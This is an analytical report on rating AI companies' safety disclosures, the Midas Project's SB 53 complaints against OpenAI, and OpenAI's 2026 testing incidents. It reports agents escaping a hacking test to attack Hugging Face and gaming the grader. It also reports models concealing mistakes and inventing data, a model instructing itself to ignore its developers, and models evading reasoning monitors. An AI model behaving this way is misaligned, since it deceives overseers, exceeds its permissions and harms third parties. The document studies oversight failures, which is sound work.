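The Stanford index has a different purpose, and a company can score very well on it while disclosing little about bioweapons tests. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scores companies out of 100 on subjects including training data, computing power, risk mitigation and economic impact. IBM came top in 2025 with 95, the highest score in the index's history, partly because it gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

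The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this overstates the decline. Between the two editions, the team changed its criteria and added four companies, xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all landed in the bottom half. If Alibaba and DeepSeek scored between 15 and 35, the other nine companies averaged about 47 to 51, which would mean the newcomers explain roughly half of the fall. The new criteria may explain some of the rest, though probably not all of Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, and the Stanford team also cites Google's delay in publishing documents for Gemini 2.5.

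The share of a score that comes from already public documents varies by edition. The first edition, in 2023, used only information the team could find. For the second, the team asked companies to submit reports. The announcement of the 2025 results doesn't separate what companies had already published from what they supplied for the rating.

### What a survey adds

The AI Safety Index relies mainly on public information and uses a company survey to fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the latest survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

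In its answers, Google named outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, including the same three it had given TIME in 2025. It also disclosed that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to the model after the final safety tests, and that the model card had not mentioned them. The changes may well have been harmless, but anyone who read the card would have assumed that Google had tested exactly the model it released.

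OpenAI answered that many of its teams were already using the model before outside testers finished their safety tests. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. That is sensible advice, but a company that answers frankly gives the graders more to criticise than one that leaves the question blank. The index partly corrects for this by counting participation in the survey as an indicator. It also counts whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Neither indicator is evidence of how carefully a company tests its models.

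The institute still can't verify companies' claims, including their survey answers, and acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful". It also struggles to distinguish companies with poor safety practices from those that merely disclose little. It doesn't grade some important matters, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

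The letter grades suggest more precision than this evidence allows. OpenAI averaged 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where a C+ is worth 2.3. In the July 2026 edition, it averaged 2.28 and dropped to a C. A difference of 0.03 between two rounds of expert opinion means nothing, and one passage of the July report still gives OpenAI a C+. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously.

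### How Tarn could write its way up the table

Suppose Tarn already has a senior manager who reviews every dangerous-capability evaluation and can delay a release, but its framework never mentions her. Tarn gets 0%, the median score, on SaferAI's criterion for an executive risk officer. Tarn then adds a page describing her role, her powers and whom she reports to, but changes nothing else. Its score might rise to 75%, which Anthropic got for documenting a similar position in detail.

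If all 65 criteria counted equally, this change would add only 0.75/65, or about 1.2 percentage points, to the total. But if Tarn started at the median of 18% and made the same kind of addition on ten criteria, it would reach almost 30% and overtake everyone except Anthropic and OpenAI.

The new score is arguably fairer to Tarn, which had the manager all along. But Tarn would get the same 75% if the manager had the title and no real power to delay anything. Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation. They score whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

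Anthropic's safety framework grade in the AI Safety Index may have risen because reviewers gave more credit for detail than they took away for weaker promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced some binding commitments, including on when to pause development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone. One of the index's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. The reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of any company's, and Anthropic had also published a second one to show how it complies with the law. But the panel had gained a member too, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell what caused the rise.

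*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers published test results and flags missing information. For each benchmark, a standard test that many developers run, the tool calculates how many of 28 documentation fields have been filled in. The paper says the measure's main limitation is that it captures "adequacy not rigor". A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a test that measures the wrong thing. Perhaps partly for this reason, Reuel and colleagues assign no grades and only show readers what is missing.

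SaferAI replies that a framework is a set of promises, and an unwritten promise is of little use to outsiders. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria for practices they think companies should document publicly. Tarn could remove its manager's powers next month without anyone outside knowing, but if the framework described her post, a journalist could ask about it. Companies may worry that detail exposes them to liability, but SaferAI sees that exposure as the accountability a framework is supposed to provide.

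This is a good defence of scoring frameworks, as long as people read the score as a measure of what a company has promised. The score doesn't show whether Tarn keeps those promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one with a detailed framework.

The Future of Life Institute also uses evidence that doesn't come from the companies. It grades them on current harms using lawsuits, reported incidents and safety benchmarks run by outside researchers. xAI failed that area after reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. This evidence does bear on companies' conduct, but it covers harms that have already become visible. A bioweapons safeguard that doesn't work may leave no trace until somebody exploits it.

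### Whether ratings change companies

The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", and press coverage helps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July grades, and Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) covered the previous set in Fortune. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

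The clearest evidence from AI concerns disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) reports that when the Stanford team asked companies to submit reports, the companies revealed information that had not been public on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. They wouldn't have published those facts in that form without the index. But the effect may not have lasted. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 the following year, a drop that seems too large to attribute to new criteria alone.

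Evidence that a rating led a company to run another test or delay a release is much harder to find. Meta looks like the most likely case, since it rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index after publishing a fuller framework in April 2026. But legal deadlines were approaching in America and Europe, and the institute connects the wave of new frameworks with those deadlines, so Meta would probably have written much of the document without the rating.

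Other companies got worse while the institute was grading them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. xAI stopped answering the surveys. Bad publicity may have restrained these companies a little, but it didn't outweigh their reasons for keeping up with competitors.

### Half a million words

Scoring depends on somebody reading the documents. In September 2026 the newsletter Free Systems counted about 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*). The system cards averaged roughly 30,700 words each. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read and the whole collection about 32. A rating group can manage that, although technical prose takes longer to read and companies keep releasing new cards. Between April and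 September 2026, Anthropic alone released seven of the models in the collection.

That pace also makes ratings go out of date. The July index used Claude Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's flagship, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by then, according to Free Systems' list of models.

The cards are hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Companies often run different tests, and even when two report the same test, they may have used different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning. The documents also lack a common layout. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

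Free Systems' own remedy was to shrink the documents to the size of trading cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra condenses a system card of about 28,000 words and gives the model 99 for capability. The cards are a pleasant way to learn what exists, but much of the criticism of Astra's system card concerned caveats and test conditions, which are the first things people cut when they shorten a document that much.

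AI tools can take over some of this work. The *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to score how complete the documentation of 50 models was, for less than $3 in total. The tool built by Reuel and colleagues covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, and relies partly on benchmark descriptions compiled by a language model. It matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", a tedious task that people do badly. One policy specialist the team interviewed called the time saved "huge", but the team has yet to test systematically how well people use the tool.

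But the tool also shows how little there is to compare. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Some of those settings may be in footnotes that nobody copied into the database. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% margin about half the time.

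A language model can read every card in a minute and list the missing settings, but it can't supply them. It can also make mistakes, and if raters let it award the points, companies could learn to write the sentences it looks for. Raters would do better to use it to find relevant passages and gaps, then check the passages themselves and ask the company about the gaps, though four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest survey didn't reply.

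## Watchdog complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

In 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by ignoring its own published rules. The complaints are a good test of whether outsiders can perform an auditor's fourth task, bringing about a consequence. Midas had no special access. It compared what OpenAI promised in one document with what it reported in another, as a reader could compare Tarn's framework with its system card. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, a sound complaint could in principle cost OpenAI money as well as embarrass it.

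### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the framework's table of safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it would "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber ability. The worry is that a model good at hacking could get round the controls meant to contain it while running inside the company.

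Midas alleged within days that OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The full argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment if it uses a model with High cyber ability internally on a large scale.
2. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.
3. OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale.
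4. OpenAI did not have the safeguards.
5. So OpenAI broke its framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

OpenAI's own *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) supplied much of the evidence. The company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but was treating it that way as a precaution. It described a monitoring system covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, which suggests heavy use, though readers can't measure the amount. It also conceded that this monitoring did not work in real time and so would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

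OpenAI could therefore dispute only the first step. It said the safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In a note in the card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

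Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed. "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote on X. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Calvin is not a neutral reader, although anyone can check the wording. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Encode, under its earlier name Encode Justice, among the sponsors of SB 53.

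The wording supports Midas's reading, though less clearly than Calvin suggests. The entry on misalignment safeguards contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added a second about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table, but in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the possible harm. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any area. If OpenAI's reading were correct, the separate entry for cybersecurity would add little to that.

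OpenAI's best argument rests on its title for the column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard exists to address the risk beside it, and that risk arises only with long-range autonomy, then a model without such autonomy doesn't need the safeguard. Long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's LessWrong post from April 2025, called the framework unclear about the role of autonomy and concluded that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards.

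The passage probably was ambiguous, but a reader had publicly pointed this out ten months before OpenAI did, which makes the company's timing harder to excuse. OpenAI then clarified the rule in the same document that announced a model the clarification exempted.

### Whether the model could act alone for long

Even on OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. A proxy evaluation measures something related to the ability being assessed. OpenAI admitted in the card that it used proxies because it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy itself.

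Outside testers' results in the card are mixed on whether the model can work autonomously for long periods. Irregular, a security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. In Irregular's other tests, when the model stopped before solving a challenge, it had often given up or asked for hints against instructions. A model that can't carry out a long attack alone might behave this way. However, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Midas added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

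None of this proves that the model could complete an attack without direction, as OpenAI's definition requires. CAISI's experts may have been steering it.

A better objection is that OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. It applied most of the High safeguards because it couldn't rule out High cyber ability, but it assumed that the model fell short on autonomy, which it also couldn't measure reliably. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5.3-Codex had met all of its cyber thresholds and that no comparable result pointed to autonomy, but OpenAI had set no robust autonomy threshold.

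The two readings of the framework also differ less in practice than they seem to. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's framework accepts a model's lack of autonomous capability as one possible argument that misalignment safeguards are sufficient. So even if Midas read the rule correctly, OpenAI might have complied by arguing in a formal safeguards report that the model lacked this capability. It would then have had to defend its proxy tests in detail.

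OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research also found covert deception rare in its tests. But when Apollo told the model to sabotage another AI system in short exercises, the model did better than human experts. Good behaviour makes the alleged breach less alarming, but it wouldn't exempt OpenAI from the framework's rule, which depends on what a model can do.

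Readers could tell by comparing the two texts that OpenAI's monitoring fell short of the company's own standard for a safeguards report, but they couldn't tell whether the model had long-range autonomy, how strong the proxy results were, or what OpenAI had meant in April 2025. An auditor could look at the test logs and earlier drafts of the framework.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, said the attacker "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack gave Midas a stronger complaint than it had in February, because OpenAI's own reading of the rule now seemed to require the safeguards. It doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged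 GPT-5.3-Codex, since the attack involved two newer and more capable models.

### Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By then OpenAI had a second framework, which OpenAI (2026) introduced on 28 May as a document about "specific regulatory obligations", including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The company said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

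OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its risk tiers run from 1 to 3.

In September, Midas accused OpenAI of at least three breaches of SB 53 in 2026. According to Forlini and Nolan, OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Midas stressed loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. Johnston told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but said a company then has to follow them.

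OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards and frameworks. It added that the newer framework explains how its existing safety practices align with regulation. In its reply, OpenAI didn't say which tiers its models were in or why the reports left the tiers out.

Part of the complaint is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI never explicitly said it would publish each model's tier. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments when a model launches. For manipulation, it set out no tiers and called its approach exploratory.

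Readers can work out the tier themselves for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, because OpenAI described Tiers 2 and 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for High and Critical. The November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose ratings Mowshowitz quotes, shows how much readers can learn this way.

| Risk | Tiers OpenAI has described | Preparedness rating of GPT-6.2 Astra | Tier a reader can infer |
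|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 1 to 3 | Critical | 3 |
| CBRN weapons | 1 to 3 | High, for biological and chemical | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No such category | None |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | No such category, though High for AI self-improvement | Unclear |

These ratings also suggest that OpenAI did not change its practice after the complaint, since it again used the older framework's levels. OpenAI also did not add tiers to the earlier card when it logged further changes to that card on 22 and 29 September (OpenAI, 2026).

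The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. It also says it documents the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model. A reader could reasonably expect one of those reports to include a conclusion about loss of control.

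OpenAI has published relevant evidence, including many tests of alignment. The GPT-6.2 Astra card reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A model in Tier 2 can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI is responsible for judging whether Astra's results meet that description and for defending its judgement, since readers can guess at the answer but can't give the company's own.

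### What happened after the complaints

Neither complaint has led to any publicly known penalty under SB 53. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the office opened an inquiry in response to Midas or ignored it.

Officials may be investigating without saying so publicly. When the attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its models' cyberattacks, the suit accused the company of stonewalling state investigations, Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The state had evidently been investigating something, but the attacks would have been reason enough even without a complaint from Midas.

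Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53, so Midas can't take OpenAI to court itself. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation, but their case would be about the retaliation.

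This arrangement protects developers from lawsuits by every critic and competitor, but it also denies outsiders a way to obtain evidence. If Midas could sue, it could ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over the autonomy tests. Instead, it has to persuade the state to ask for them. Even if the state won, the penalty for the three reports would be at most $3 million, counting each report as one violation.

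OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published the clearer wording it promised in February. When Nolan quoted the Preparedness Framework in July, the wording of its rule for Critical models hadn't changed since April 2025.

OpenAI has changed its safeguards more than its wording. In August, it announced that it was monitoring for misalignment whenever Astra was used as an agent, including during training and testing, and that the monitors could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This is much closer to what Midas wanted than the delayed monitoring of February. But OpenAI announced it after the Hugging Face attack, while preparing for a model with Critical cyber ability, so the complaint probably had little influence.

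Critics of Astra's alignment claims had more success than Midas, since OpenAI revised Astra's system card within six days of publishing it. Adding a few tier numbers would have been easier than rewriting the alignment section. OpenAI may have thought Midas was wrong. It may also have worried that adding the tiers after an accusation of lawbreaking would look like an admission, in which case the legal threat made a correction less likely.

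### Whether complaints encourage vague promises

Johnston called the February case "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. But this gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. If Tarn had promised "appropriate outside testing" instead of two weeks of it, nobody could have shown that four days broke the promise. Watchdogs would then find most of their violations at companies that had made specific promises.

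OpenAI's two frameworks offer some evidence for this worry. The Preparedness Framework requires a list of safeguards for High cyber ability, and for Critical ability it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework keeps the descriptions of both levels but doesn't tie particular safeguards to any tier, although Forlini and Nolan reported that it does. Instead, OpenAI promises to implement "appropriate safety mitigations" and keep risks at acceptable levels.

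OpenAI designates the vaguer document as its framework under SB 53. In February, Midas could argue that the law required OpenAI to keep the specific promises in the Preparedness Framework, but by July Nolan was describing that framework as a voluntary commitment. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so a lawyer might still argue that both count. But it will now be harder to show that OpenAI broke the law if it breaks one of the specific promises.

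The comparison shows that OpenAI was vaguer where the law applied most directly, which fits the worry, but it doesn't show that Midas's complaints were the cause. Although the Frontier Governance Framework came out less than four months after the first complaint, lawyers writing one document for both California and the European Union would probably have chosen cautious wording anyway. OpenAI also left the more specific framework in place and made some new commitments, such as publishing any material change to the newer framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

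Vague wording also gives a company only limited protection from criticism. Both of Midas's complaints concerned passages that OpenAI could read more narrowly than its critics did, but the company still received bad publicity. In July, several experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached the Critical level. Johnston agreed, but admitted that the definition was open to dispute because it requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels". Peter Wildeford responded that if the attack didn't qualify, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold works. The ambiguity might well help OpenAI in court, however.

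A fairly specific promise may even have constrained OpenAI. In August, the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security controls. The Preparedness Framework requires roughly this, although pausing some work may not be the same as halting development. The attack would also have been a strong reason to pause without any framework. To check whether OpenAI kept its promise, someone would need to know exactly which work continued and when the company had specified its new safeguards.

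Rating groups, by contrast, discourage vagueness, since SaferAI gives a framework more credit for a firm commitment than for a tentative one. California could do more by prescribing more of the content itself. For example, it could require every transparency report to state a conclusion about loss of control, which a company couldn't avoid by writing a vaguer framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* suggests that OpenAI might not object to tougher rules in general.

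## What outsiders could not learn from the documents

Midas built its complaints by comparing one OpenAI document with another. An auditor would also compare the documents with the company's own records, which outsiders almost never see. OpenAI's testing incidents of 2026 give a rare indication of how much this matters, because investigations, a lawsuit and the company's later reports revealed facts that its earlier documents had left out.

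In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing got out of their test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a hacking test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

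### What OpenAI had published beforehand

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two danger levels, High and Critical. Models at either level needed safeguards before deployment, but OpenAI promised safeguards during development only for Critical models, whether or not it planned to release them. In the system card for *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI rated Sol, the flagship version that later took part in the attack, as High but not Critical for cyberattacks.

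A careful reader of these two documents could have seen that the framework asked for little protection inside the company until a model reached Critical, apart from the disputed rule on large-scale internal use, which Midas had raised in February. This was a problem because a model that is good at hacking can endanger other people's computers before its release as well as after. The danger may be greater before release, because testers turn off the model's refusals to measure its full ability.

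The documents were more reassuring about monitoring. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI described a system covering all internal use of its coding agent through the standard tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that before the attack the company had monitored its models' written reasoning during many large training runs and most internal coding work. It had not run those monitors on the hacking tests from which the models escaped.

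Both accounts can be true. The February card gave readers some accurate information about coding agents but none about hacking tests, and readers would have had to notice the omission themselves.

The tests also lacked many of the protections that customers get. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software in place. Suppose the rate is 1 run in 10,000 with these protections and 1 in 100 without them. A system card that gives only the lower rate is accurate, but a tester who runs each of the hacking test's 898 tasks once without the protections should expect about nine attempts.

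The model most responsible for the attack had no system card. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 and says it was a research model that the company never meant to release. Developers publish system cards when they release a model, so outsiders could not have learned about this one by reading them.

### Warnings inside the company

OpenAI had some warning. It says an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating through an unauthorised channel, and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI released Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations the same day, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

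In early July the agents' activity knocked out that internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not realise what the team in May had seen or why it mattered.

If that is right, the company was not simply hiding a known danger from readers. The people who could have stopped the tests hadn't made the connection, so whoever wrote the system card could hardly have reported the result. An auditor who interviewed both teams might have made the connection, but might also have missed it, as OpenAI's own staff did with more time and better access than most auditors get.

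### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It also said its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", although the models had just left that environment.

The August account is more specific and less flattering to OpenAI. Unusual activity involving the company's internal systems set off one of its security alerts on 19 July, about a week after the main attack. Staff investigating the alert connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. So OpenAI did detect the unusual activity itself, but it apparently did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

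California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a third version in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November. He writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later.

The accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps Bonta's lawyers are counting Hugging Face's public announcement as the moment it informed OpenAI, or perhaps OpenAI told investigators something that differs from its blog posts. The difference matters because it determines whether the monitoring system raised the alarm a week late and needs to be faster, or never raised it and needs replacing. The alert records and the messages between the two companies would probably settle the question quickly, but outsiders have neither and can establish only that the accounts conflict.

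### How the logs changed OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI also changed its explanation for the models' behavior. In July it wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extremes for a narrow goal.

By late August, after reviewing the models' reasoning and messages, the company still described cheating on the test as a main cause. But it also reported that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and information that might help the group. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking for days because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. Others objected or refused to take part.

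Better test design might be enough if the models were only fixated on a test, but if agents can take up goals from one another, the company also has to train them to distrust instructions from other agents, which OpenAI says it is now doing. The July explanation seemed honest and was written by people with full access to the evidence, yet it left out much of what they found after reading more of it. Readers of a system card usually have only a summary like this, with no later version to compare it with.

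Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives outside OpenAI were demanding more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wouldn't answer journalists' questions while the investigation was under way. In August the company published extracts from the agents' reasoning. These are vivid and often embarrassing to OpenAI, which counts in their favour, but the company decided which extracts to publish.

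OpenAI also said in August that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This claim needs checking because, during the same investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to make its monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. If the system it describes includes those improvements, it should do well on this incident, and the result doesn't show how well it would catch a new kind of attack. An auditor could test the monitor as it stood on 1 July, or run the current one on incidents that OpenAI hadn't used for tuning.

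### People with more access

OpenAI did let some outsiders see more. The security company CrowdStrike helped check its account of what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI had said in July that this work would inform its technical report, and that the two groups would publish their findings along with the scope of their evaluation and the terms of their engagement. Readers can use those terms to judge how far to rely on the findings, as Staufer and colleagues recommended for any evaluation.

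However, all of this happened after the attack, and OpenAI invited the reviewers. Their work improves the public account of an already well-known incident, but it couldn't have warned anyone in June.

Reviewers who get access to a model before its release can learn things that readers can't, but mostly about what they were asked to test. SecureBio, for example, tested Sol with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off and found that Sol beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested on three measures. That access let SecureBio measure Sol's knowledge of biology better than an ordinary account would have, but gave it no reason to ask whether OpenAI was monitoring its own hacking tests.

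A reviewer may also know more than she can share, as METR did when Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment. Readers got a conclusion from an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence, which is worth more than Anthropic's conclusion alone, but they still had to take it largely on trust.

Employees see the most. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

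The remark is about what test scores leave out, such as whether staff feel able to delay a release or whether a worrying observation reaches the people in charge. OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May suggests that at least the second was a real problem, and no table of results in a system card would have shown it. The remark doesn't mean the reports were false, since a company with a bad culture can still publish correct scores.

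### Six incidents, 27, or more than 80

Outsiders could not learn from the documents how often the models had misbehaved. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, together with a procedure for disclosing more. Two months later California alleged a far higher number. The two figures are separate counts, though they are easy to misread as one count that grew.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
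|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI, 16 September | Reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" |
| 27 | California, 16 November | Incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to the public |
| More than 80 | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office, according to California | Times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing |

The wording used for the six incidents comes from OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and covers more than loss of control. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several cases in which models looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, or communicated between training runs that should have been separate. Most people would call these a loss of control. In another case, during Sol's training, models concealed mistakes and invented missing data, which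 is dishonest but does not involve escaping anything.

What counts as one incident also varies. One report concerns an unreleased model that wrote instructions to itself into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and counted them as one incident. (They seem unrelated to the 27 incidents in California's count.) Another report covers uploads on two occasions. If OpenAI had counted each summary and each occasion separately, its six incidents would have become at least 33.

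The six and the 80 use different definitions, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. The comparison between 27 and 80 is more worrying. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, both figures count incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If so, the company had made public at most about a third of them.

The figure of over 80 also needs some caution, because California Attorney General Bonta doesn't define losing control where he gives it. He can't be counting each agent separately, since the Hugging Face attack alone involved hundreds. Quite minor episodes might qualify under the broad definition in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so many of the undisclosed incidents could be trivial. They could also include some that OpenAI would rather not discuss. A list with a sentence on each incident would resolve this, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused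 to provide detailed information on all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the gap. Under its September procedure, OpenAI publishes simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases involving other companies take longer. An organisation with an unrepaired security hole wouldn't want it made public. Kai Chen, of OpenAI's alignment team, also pointed out to Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common standard for disclosing such events, and that OpenAI was disclosing them voluntarily.

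That lack of a standard makes comparisons with other developers nearly impossible. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He may be right, but a rival with no published incidents might be safer than OpenAI, might not be looking for incidents, or might not be disclosing them, and readers couldn't tell which from its system cards.

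### What subpoenas obtained

SB 53, California's main AI safety law, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so officials had to ask about it. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI about the agent's escape, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on the 30th.

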